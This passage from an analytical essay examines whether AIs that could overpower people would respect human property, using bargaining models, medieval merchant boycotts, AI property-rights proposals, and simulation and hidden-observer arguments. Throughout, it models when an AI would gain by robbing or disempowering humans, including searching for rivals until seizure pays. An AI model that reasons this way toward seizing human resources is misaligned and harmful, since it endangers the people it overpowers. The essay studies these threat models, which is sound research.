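Patience favors war in every row. Dominance favors peace, because war would save very unequal sides little in arms spending. But that peace can still be miserable for the weaker side. If the stronger side has a 99 percent chance of winning, δ is 0.95 and war would destroy 30 percent of the income, the two sides stay at peace, and the weaker side gets about 16 percent of the income each year and spends about 14 percent on arms.

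The model probably overstates the case for war. It assumes that arms last only a year, but sides with durable weapons would spend less to keep the peace. It also excludes strategies that reward or punish past conduct, which make cooperation possible in the folk theorem. Skaperdas defends this exclusion, arguing that such strategies require trust that enemies would find hard to maintain. He adds that the folk theorem shows only that patient parties can cooperate, not that they will. Both points seem right for an AI and people who expect a struggle for control, but less so for parties that have traded peacefully for years.

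### Observers who can respond

Reputation can make a strong party respect boundaries only if that party expects to want something from others later, those others find out what it does, and their response matters to it. Medieval trade is a good test of these conditions because foreign merchants regularly brought valuable goods to cities whose rulers could easily rob them.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds helped deter rulers from robbing merchants by organizing boycotts. Greif develops the argument in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Losing a single merchant does little to deter a ruler, especially once trade has grown. A ruler admits merchants until the last one adds almost nothing to his income, and he can then rob one of them and lose little future tax revenue.

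Suppose each merchant pays the ruler 0.1 a year in taxes and carries goods worth 30, and the ruler's discount factor is 0.95. One merchant's future taxes are worth only 2, so the ruler gains by robbing him. If sixteen merchants would leave in response, the ruler would lose taxes worth 32, which is more than the stolen goods are worth.

For a boycott to deter robbery, merchants have to hear about the robbery and agree that it was one. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, point out that a good reputation can keep traders honest only if others know how they have behaved. In a large community, keeping track of everyone else would be far too much work for each trader, but institutions such as private judges can make reputation work with much less information. Guilds similarly collected complaints and decided when a boycott should begin and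 end.

Keeping a boycott together is harder. As merchants leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the ruler, who then has a reason to treat him well. This makes the ruler's promise of good treatment to anyone who breaks the boycott credible, and merchants are tempted to accept it. Greif and his coauthors concluded that guilds needed power over their own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree, arguing that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need to enforce embargoes internally.

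The history of the German merchants in Bruges fits the original argument fairly well. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town. Bruges came to terms two years later. It then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but went on abusing the Germans, whose local association had no control over German merchants elsewhere.

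In 1284, several German towns imposed an embargo on Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers, and a famine forced Norway to make amends. When merchants from Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled them from all the German trading associations abroad. With this discipline, the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309 and won. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges gave in two years later.

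These boycotts worked partly because the rulers' power was local. A ruler could rob the merchants in his city, but he couldn't reach those who had stayed home or the goods kept there. If the ruler in the example above could rob all hundred merchants in the trade at once, he would gain 3,000 and lose future taxes worth 200, and no boycott could deter him. A dominant AI might be in that position, since it could seize people's property wherever they kept it. People could still boycott an AI whose reach was limited, or one that needed their continuing work, but they would have to resist the generous offers it would make to anyone who left the boycott.

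A dominant AI's reputation with other AIs might matter more, especially if they held property under the same laws as people. It might also worry about observers it couldn't detect. But it could behave as Bruges did after 1280, honoring its agreements with those who could hurt it and robbing those who couldn't. Other powerful AIs would have reason to object only if they thought its treatment of people was evidence of how it would treat them.

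## Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

Some writers think AIs would uphold human property rights to protect their own. If many AIs own property under the same laws as people, they all rely on those laws. An AI that saw others seize human property might expect to lose its own property next, and would then have a reason to stop them even if it cared nothing about people.

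The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to live in. A worker would want a country that valued their skills, while a retiree, with few skills to sell, would look for low prices and neighbors who don't rob people. Neither would care much how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson argues, people will be like retirees. If the robots keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves, even a small share of a very rich economy should support people comfortably.

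*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that an AI that wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. But Hanson's claim is partly about what is feasible. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that enforcing contracts between older and younger generations would be easier and safer than trying to prove that every future generation of AI will have benign values.

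Hanson's post gives little reason why robots would use one law for both purposes. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another LessWrong essay, suggests a mechanism. Law works because a majority, weighted by power, has committed to siding with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of the agents who would otherwise punish the robbery, and any of them might report the plot. Potential recruits also have to consider that they would then belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing its minorities, and that they might be in the next minority it robs.

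Neither obstacle depends on kindness, although the essay concedes that kindness may provide some of the protection people have today. Nobody robs left-handed people as a group, but few people would want to, so criminals and hated minorities are a better test of the obstacles. The essay tentatively concludes that even these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but that a majority can fairly easily take their property under the guise of justice.

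### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He proposes giving AIs with stable goals the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi starts with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property everywhere else. People would fear for their own holdings and stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

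The historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state seized industry and requisitioned crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain all of the decline.

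Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, points out that the Russians who lost their property were also the ones producing the goods. But Assadi's argument is supposed to hold even when AIs do all the work and people live on income from land and shares. Taking property from people who produce nothing would not discourage those who do produce. The AIs could adopt a rule that only owners who produce nothing lose their property.

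Assadi replies that AIs become obsolete too. Suppose three kinds of AI, some stronger than others, all have paid work. If they rob people for being obsolete, the weakest AIs can expect the same once newer models take their jobs, and by then they will have savings to lose. This gives them a reason to oppose robbing the obsolete while they can still withhold their work. The argument assumes that AI progress continues after people stop working, and that older AIs can't keep upgrading themselves. Assadi says that if AIs can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps people can be too. Filan doubts it, because an AI can be designed to be upgradable, while nobody designed the human brain that way. This seems reasonable, though Assadi's argument doesn't depend on upgrading people.

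Even if the C AIs never expect to become obsolete, Assadi thinks they would still worry about a general strike by the weaker AIs. Suppose the weaker AIs do 40 percent of the work and earn 40 percent of output, while human property yields 1 percent. If robbing the humans led the weaker AIs to demand 5 percent more pay, the C AIs would lose 2 percent of output a year, twice what they could gain from the robbery.

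Filan asks why the C AIs wouldn't rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempts people, since Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't turn it into copies of themselves. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, and weak AIs facing ruin could destroy their own data centers. Small models may also be the cheapest way to do repetitive jobs, in which case the C AIs would have to build new ones to replace them.

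An AI that cares only about expected wealth would be better off leaving human property alone if taking it raised the AI's chance of later losing everything by more than the human share of all property. Suppose people own 1 percent, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would grow by about 1 percent, so an added risk of more than one percentage point would outweigh the gain. A slight fear of later loss is therefore enough to protect a small human share. If people own 90 percent, taking it would have to make the AI's later ruin almost certain before the AI would be better off leaving it alone.

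Growth in the AIs' wealth therefore helps people, even against AIs that are sure to win, because it gives the AIs more of their own property to lose. This also makes the argument weakest early on, when people own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to depend on human institutions during that period because the AIs' abilities are so uneven. An AI that can solve olympiad problems but can't book a flight has to work with people for a while, and it would build up its wealth under their laws.

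### Three other rules the AIs could adopt

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, which the AIs would keep only if they would lose more than they gained by moving to a different one. Assadi considers three alternatives.

Under one of them, only a single superintelligent entity has property rights. Assadi accepts that such an entity would have no reason to leave others any property, but thinks it is unlikely to arise. It would probably require AI software to improve itself explosively while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this happens if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI research has met this condition. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data, so Assadi puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10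 percent, and describes the data behind this estimate as extremely noisy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is hard to say whether there will be one dominant AI or several. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that several AIs might become one by merging or by jointly building a successor to represent them all.

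Another possible rule gives property rights only to entities with a superhuman ability to coordinate. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect if there are many AIs. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without also declaring that most of the Earth belongs to humans, so an AI could be completely reliable toward other AIs and still rob people. Similarly, people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Humans did not respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often did not respect that of other human cultures.

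Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs may not have to judge one another by past conduct. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or oversee the construction of a third AI that they all trust. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the hen example. If an AI can check directly whether its partner will rob it, it learns nothing more from how the partner treats people, so seeing people robbed would not make it fear being next.

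Assadi replies that coordination is hard even for perfectly rational parties, because they have private information and can't always commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Neural networks are opaque, even to themselves. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and less capable parties might be unable to inspect it. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not so well that they can ignore each other's track records. That is plausible for the near future, but it is harder to be confident about AIs that have had a long time to redesign themselves, which are also the ones most likely to have no use for people.

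Assadi also thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. Following the writer Katja Grace, Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs and people can make each other offers. Large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to robbery between parties who share a legal system. Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on the beach, even though he may never understand Amazon's contracts and software.

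However, a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller. The example shows that a weak party can keep its property next to a far more sophisticated one, but not that it could do so if companies like Amazon controlled the police. Applying it to people and AIs assumes that the AIs would maintain the state's role in protecting property, which is the point in dispute.

Filan raises a different objection, based on how people treat animals. People kill pigs, and the possibility that future AIs might follow their example hasn't stopped them. Assadi replies that animals don't observe a rule against killing either. Assadi adds that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have considered this, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. This is only casual evidence, but it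 suggests that a party can expect stronger successors and still not worry much about the precedent it sets.

The last alternative gives property rights to AIs only because they are AIs. Assadi points out that the world can be divided in countless ways and that most divisions don't lead to war, let alone extermination. Future conflicts might well be between mixed coalitions of people and AIs. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to unite them against people, since they would then share a grievance, as slaves did in revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

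*Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats a clear dividing line as more dangerous than Assadi does. Agents join an attack more readily when they expect everyone on their side to join, and a clear line makes that easier to expect. If the line is obvious enough, robbing the people on the other side can also look like a special case that sets no precedent. The essay therefore recommends having a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, all under the same laws, so that there is no obvious point at which to stop applying the law.

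This looks like the weakest point in the argument, because people and AIs differ in origin, speed and material, and it is hard to think of a clearer dividing line. Still, AIs would have to be very confident that the line would hold before they could disregard the precedent set by robbing people. If people own 1 percent of everything, an AI would have to believe that robbing them raised its own risk of being robbed by less than one percentage point.

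A single defector might also start the process. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, even though it would be a mistake. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent. Once one has, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system. Their motive to do so would be strongest before the first seizure succeeded.

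### Contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, make a proposal similar to Assadi's, but theirs requires people to be useful. They begin with present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable AI has a reason to resist. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

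| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

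Salib and Goldstein propose much smaller contracts, such as an AI supplying a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In their example of a single sale, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without contract law, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5, so nobody trades. If the partner can sue, the cheater gets only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

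The AI also needs the right to own what it earns, or its owner could confiscate its earnings. It needs the right to sue for injury too, because otherwise people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it. In effect, the right to sue makes respect for the AI's boundaries the default in bargaining.

Each sale earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but sales can be repeated. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned more than 5,000, so trading indefinitely is worth more than attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides could then credibly commit to peace.

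Only future sales give an AI a reason not to attack, because it keeps its gains from past sales either way. Even after 10,000 sales, it must expect at least another 1,667 for trade to be worth more than attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just raise the number of sales needed. But, as in other repeated dealings, discounting can also make any number of sales insufficient. With a discount factor of δ per sale, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a sale every day, this corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which isn't demanding, but with only one sale a year the AI has to be extraordinarily patient.

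Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be trading when the other strikes. If endless trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it will attack only if it thinks people are more than 83 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,500, that threshold falls to 33 percent. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving the AIs evidence of what people intend. They favor granting the rights early, while people could still dominate the AIs, because the gesture is more believable when people give something up to make it.

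In their model, each party must either trade at the given price or try to destroy the other side, so an AI cannot use its strength to get better terms. An AI that could win a war might instead threaten one and demand most of the gains from every sale, as in Nash's model of threats. The right to sue would prevent this, but only if a court could enforce it against the AI.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power. They exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They write that granting or withholding rights would make no difference against those AIs.

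They expect few AIs to be in that class, because of comparative advantage. Imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. It might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, so that it could use every chip for mathematics. It could pay them in energy, which people need more than they need advanced chips. But if the AI were short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this exception. (As Mohseni's leverage condition implies, people's work also has to be worth more to the AI than the resources they live on.)

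### Who enforces the law

In reply to Hanson and to Salib and Goldstein, Mohseni argues that laws would protect people if they still bound an AI after people had lost their leverage, but that someone would have to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. If the enforcement is a constraint built into the AI itself, that constraint is a form of alignment. In Mohseni's view, relying on law therefore leaves open whether the enforcer is aligned.

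Assadi describes another kind of enforcer, an AI that protects people only because it fears for its own property. If that fear is real, the AI doesn't have to care about people, but it would enforce only the parts of the law it needed. For example, a heavy tax on biological landowners might not alarm any AI that owns property, even if an open seizure of human land would alarm all of them.

Property law has taken very different forms, as Assadi notes, and most of them supported working economies. AIs could therefore keep a reliable property system and still change its rules at people's expense. Salib and Goldstein note that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies can't vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Retirees with nothing to sell would lack that protection. In the interview, Assadi expects some people to lose property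 in future wars and revolutions, but considers this much less serious than losing everything.

### When there is only one dominant AI

The proposals of Assadi and of Salib and Goldstein fail under different conditions. The table shows which motive for restraint remains in each case.

| | People supply something the AIs need | People supply nothing the AIs need |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable AIs | Gains from trade; fear of being next | Fear of being next |
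| One dominant AI | Gains from trade | Neither |

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They suggest that this may not be a simplification, since copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker. Their comparison between trade and attack therefore still applies to a single AI that wants what people sell. But contracts with that AI would be unenforceable, because no court could make it pay. It would keep each bargain only if it wanted another, and it could use threats to set the price.

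Very little of Assadi's argument applies to a dominant AI. People may still work and invest less when they expect to be robbed, but this matters to the AI only if it wants their work, and it can have copies of itself do the work without offering the copies property. It has no stronger AI to fear, no weaker AIs whose strike would hurt it, and no need to recruit a majority, since it is already stronger than everyone else combined. Assadi accepts this, writing that an AI that could kill everyone and rebuild industry by itself would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". People might still be able to make the robbery harder by fighting back, as insurgents do, but that protection doesn't come from the property system.

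In the AXRP interview, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The remaining risk comes mainly from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

The number of machines doesn't settle which case applies. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of instances that work toward the same end as one AI. The danger changes gradually between one agent and many. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that three agents that together have half the world's power can plan a takeover much more easily than millions can. In Assadi's argument, people are protected by the number of separate owners who would each have to feel safe before agreeing to the robbery. A million copies of one model might count as a single owner if each copy was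 content for any other to hold the property.

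## Uncertainty about rivals and hidden observers

An AI that seems dominant may still have stronger parties to fear, because it may not know about everyone it might have to deal with. Another AI could be hiding in a government laboratory, or a distant civilisation could be expanding towards Earth. The AI's whole world could even be a simulation whose operators want to see how it treats people it can overpower. An AI that can't rule these possibilities out may have a selfish reason for restraint, even if no such party exists.

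### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI would gain G by taking what people hold. Let r be the chance that a stronger party exists, finds out, and makes the AI lose L because of what it did. Respecting the boundary pays if

rL > G.

If the AI would lose everything, r has to exceed q, the weaker side's share of the total. When people hold 1 percent, a chance of just over 1 percent is therefore enough. The arithmetic is the same in Assadi's argument, but there the threat comes from known AIs that share the AI's property system.

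The table shows how high r has to be. The last column is for a risk-averse AI that values resources by their square root.

| Weaker side's share (q) | AI would lose everything | AI would lose half | AI would lose everything and is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | never enough | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | never enough | 68% |

A party counts towards r only if its response to the AI depends on how the AI treats people. A rival that would attack the AI anyway, or that doesn't care about people, gives the AI no reason to leave them alone.

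### Rivals the AI has not found

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and protect themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replies that these drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, partly because a lower chance of success weakens its motive to try. The AI's choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure.

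Suppose an AI values success at 100 and failure at 0. If cooperating is worth 10 to it, it attacks when its chance of success is above 10 percent. Raising the value of cooperating to 60 raises that threshold to 60 percent. Shulman therefore suggests building AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that bring the value of cooperating closer to the value of successful aggression. In a later conference abstract, Shulman adds that AIs in this position would tend to be averse to risking their resources, with a narrow class of exceptions, which would put most of them nearer the last column of the table.

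Shulman considers an AI that is unsure it can beat people. The same comparison applies to an AI that is sure it can beat people but unsure who else exists, except that "success" now means both winning and escaping punishment afterwards.

An AI can reduce this uncertainty by searching for rivals. Suppose it starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a hidden rival on Earth would punish it, and each search would find such a rival half the time. After two searches that find nothing, the suspicion falls to 1.3 percent, and after three it is below 0.7 percent. If people hold 1 percent of the total, the AI then does better by taking their share. Fear of an undetected rival may therefore protect people only until the AI has searched enough.

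Fear of a rival can also give the AI a reason to seize people's property from the start. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a hostile rival will attack the AI whatever it does. If the AI leaves people their 1 percent, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. If it seizes their factories and power plants now, that chance rises to 60 percent. On average, the AI ends up with 89.1 percent of the total if it leaves people their share and 92 percent if it seizes it. To deter the AI, the chance that a separate party would punish the seizure would have to be just over 3 percent, compared with 1 percent without the rival.

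These numbers are invented, but the motive is familiar from arms races, and it is probably strongest when an AI first becomes able to take over and other AIs are close behind. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rivals the AI imagines care about its conduct or only about its strength.

### Distant civilisations

An AI cannot learn about parties elsewhere by searching Earth. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation, other superintelligences or a god. Bostrom gives several independent reasons: humanity may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or immensely large, and some theories in physics imply many universes.

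Even if the host cannot reach Earth, it could influence an AI here by predicting how the AI behaves and acting on that prediction in places the host controls. If the AI cares about those places, it has a reason to behave as the host would like. The AI might also come within the host's physical reach later, for instance when two expanding civilisations meet.

Bostrom thinks there may be norms at this scale, as there are within clubs and between countries, and that a superintelligence would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect them. He expects superintelligences to comply insofar as the reasons are prudential, since those apply even to an AI with no moral motivation.

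This doesn't yet protect people, because the draft is mainly about what kind of AI humanity should build and leaves the content of the norms open. Bostrom lists several ways such an order might weigh its members, including one vote per person, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for more powerful civilisations. Under either of the last two, an AI that took everything people owned might still comply with the norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the idea rests on assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AIs, and that these assumptions need better support. That seems right, and one of the hardest to support is the one that matters most here, that the host cares how the strong treat the weak.

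### Simulations that pay for restraint

Simulation arguments can be more specific about what the observer wants. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes the basic mechanism, in which one agent simulates another and cooperates in reality only if the simulated agent cooperated. If the other agent knows this and can't tell whether it is in the simulation, it has a reason to cooperate.

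Bostrom applied a similar idea to powerful AI and called it "anthropic capture". As *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) explains it, an AI that has modest goals and thinks it may be in a simulation might behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

Matolcsi (2024) gives the most detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi proposes that if, in some worlds, humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, people there run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI and watch what happens when an AI takes over.

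An AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

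An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure it isn't being tested. Let s be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability s and gives up one with probability 1 − s. If it values planets equally, sparing Earth is the better choice when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9 percent). If it thinks there is only an even chance that the simulators would hand over the ten planets, the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

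*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that an AI with insatiable goals might think it was very probably simulated and still act as if it weren't, because it could achieve so much more in the real world. That would be a good reason to refuse if the simulators wanted the whole universe, but Matolcsi answers this objection by asking for only one planet and letting the AI have the rest.

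*Achilles Heels* also points out that an AI may gradually stop believing in simulators who never intervene. Bostrom's draft suggests a partial reply: a simulation's purpose may require its operators not to interfere, so the lack of intervention is weak evidence against their existence. Matolcsi expects the belief to fade as the AI expands, because simulating a larger world takes more resources, and therefore requires the change to the AI's code to come first.

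The offer also protects less than a boundary-based default would. It covers Earth, but not the rest of the solar system or anything people might have built there. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some population alive and free. An AI would therefore kill most people and accept the smaller reward if doing so gained it an advantage worth more than eight planets.

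### Soares's objections

Matolcsi wrote the post largely in reply to Nate Soares, who argued in an earlier essay that decision theory and simulation arguments won't persuade a superintelligence to be generous. They agree that people today can't build a simulation that would fool such an AI, that nobody can get half the universe from an AI in exchange for less than half, and that a smart AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats. Partly because of the threat concern, Matolcsi offers a reward and promises that even an uncooperative AI will not be worse off for having existed.

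Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to people, since they might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals effectively. Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who would want to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. The descendants of a successful humanity are an obvious answer, and they have at least as much reason to do it as the descendants of a victorious AI.

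Soares also doubts that there are enough successful civilisations to supply the resources for such a trade. A 20 percent chance, in someone's estimate, that humanity builds safe AI doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20 percent of the branches described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even though people don't know which way. If success would have required 75 fair quantum coin flips to all land the right way, the successful branches would have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Soares calculates that even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for those in the failed branches.

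Matolcsi answers that the payers could even be a human civilisation that diverged from ours two hundred years ago, if it was once unsure of its own survival and thought of the same plan. Soares accepts that quantum events make far more difference over decades, since they change who is born, but replies that more distant relatives would have many more doomed populations to help and less reason to favor ours. Other commenters propose something like an insurance pool, in which any species that succeeds helps some of those that failed. Soares thinks the premiums would be high, because failures are likely to be correlated.

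The two later discussed a bet, and Soares conceded that an AI should generally accept the simulators' offer if the simulations are convincing enough. Instead of inventing a test case, the simulators might be able to look for a real species nearby that was about to lose control of its own AI. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone would have the resources to honor such offers and would choose to do so.

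Wei Dai commented that people today can't bind their distant successors, who may feel no more obliged to honor the plan than an adult feels to spend a fortune on comic books because of a childhood vow. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that even this fraction would matter to future utilitarians, who might not see diminishing returns from extra resources. Matolcsi's plan needs only a few people to keep the promise, which makes it more plausible, but an AI would still have to guess whether such people exist.

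Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that a victorious AI could also run simulations. If it ran vastly more of them than humanity's descendants did, a young AI would conclude that it was probably in an AI-run simulation, where it could do as it liked. But this wouldn't change the decision of an AI that only wants real planets. Such an AI loses nothing by giving up a simulated planet, so it still compares the chance of being in a human-run simulation with the chance of being in the real world, and the extra simulations shrink both chances in the same proportion. Matolcsi points out that the victorious AI would have to outbid humanity by rewarding its simulated copies for taking Earth. An AI that cared only about its own survival is harder to predict, because its successor could promise every copy a long life. Matolcsi admits not knowing how to reason about that case.

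### Observers who want opposite things

So far, every observer has either favored restraint or been indifferent. Suppose there is also a chance, t, of a party that would destroy the AI for showing restraint, perhaps because it wanted only bold and effective AIs as partners. With r as the chance of a party that would destroy it for taking, and assuming that it faces at most one of them, respect pays only if

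r − t > q(1 − t).

When people hold 1 percent and r is 5 percent, the AI gains by respecting their boundaries if t is 3 percent, but not if t is 5 percent. Two opposed observers who are equally likely cancel out, so the AI takes what it wants. Philosophers object to Pascal's wager on similar grounds, since there may be a god who punishes belief as well as one who rewards it.

Opposed observers aren't hard to imagine. Bostrom allows that the host could be anything from a unified group to one whose members are in open conflict. If most of its members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control, and such AIs tended to share a goal, the host might prefer that humanity lose control of its AI too. An observer that ran simulations for entertainment would also have unusual preferences. *A testable framework for AI alignment* cites Hanson's argument that people who may be living in a simulation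 should try to be more entertaining and care less about others.

The problem is worse when the AI takes a very long view. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose an expanding AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could ever reach. If sparing people delayed the AI by a year, and an observer would take everything from it for not sparing them, a one in a hundred million chance of such an observer would justify restraint, and hardly any AI could be that sure it was alone. But an equally remote chance of an observer with the opposite preference would cancel this reason for restraint.

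The AI's own values raise a similar problem. Greenblatt argues that slight concern for people could be enough to save them, but a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, another post by Soares, notes that a tiny preference against their survival would be just as decisive. Weak beliefs about observers could likewise decide the outcome either way, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the AI expects observers to favor or oppose people's survival.

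Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it gives up trying to please any of them, but considers this unlikely because a successful humanity stands out as a candidate. This argument has some merit, since people have written down a plan to reward restraint, and nobody seems to have published a serious plan to reward AIs for robbing the weak. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses a hostile AI directly and lists reasons why exterminating humanity is not in its interest. An AI would discount such messages, since people would write them whether or not anyone intended to reward it. But they are some evidence about what humanity's descendants might want, and there is less evidence of any kind about aliens or other AIs.

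A hidden observer who wants people to survive is more plausible than one who wants an AI to respect their property. If the possibility of hidden observers protects people at all, the protection would therefore probably be closer to the mercy Greenblatt describes, in which sparing people takes few of the AI's resources, than to a default of respecting their boundaries.

### When uncertainty leads to war

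An AI that is unsure of people's strength may hold back, but it may also make demands that people refuse. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects disagreements about strength to be a major cause of conflict. In the bargaining model, suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The AI thinks its chance of winning is a, and people think the AI's chance is b. The AI insists on at least a(1 − d) and people insist on at least (1 − b)(1 − d). These demands add up to more than the whole if

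a − b > d/(1 − d).

If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, no peaceful split can satisfy both sides once the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points above people's estimate of that chance. For example, if the AI thinks it has a 95 percent chance of winning and people think it has a 60 percent chance, the AI insists on at least 76 percent of the resources and people insist on at least 32 percent, for a total of 108 percent.

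Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such gaps. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and people and AIs have never fought a war. The methods of fighting might be unfamiliar, since biological weapons may not affect machines and AIs may make decisions in nanoseconds. Many people assume that AIs will always be docile, so they may treat victory as certain. Bluffs are also more likely to work when nobody can measure AI capabilities well.

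War can follow even if the AI's beliefs are reasonable. Suppose people are either weak, in which case they would get 1 percent from a war, or secretly strong, in which case they would get 30 percent and the AI 60 percent. The AI could offer them 30 percent, which they would accept either way, or 1 percent, which they would accept only if weak. The low offer is better for the AI unless it thinks people are at least 74 percent likely to be strong. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, it makes the low offer and accepts a 20 percent risk of war.

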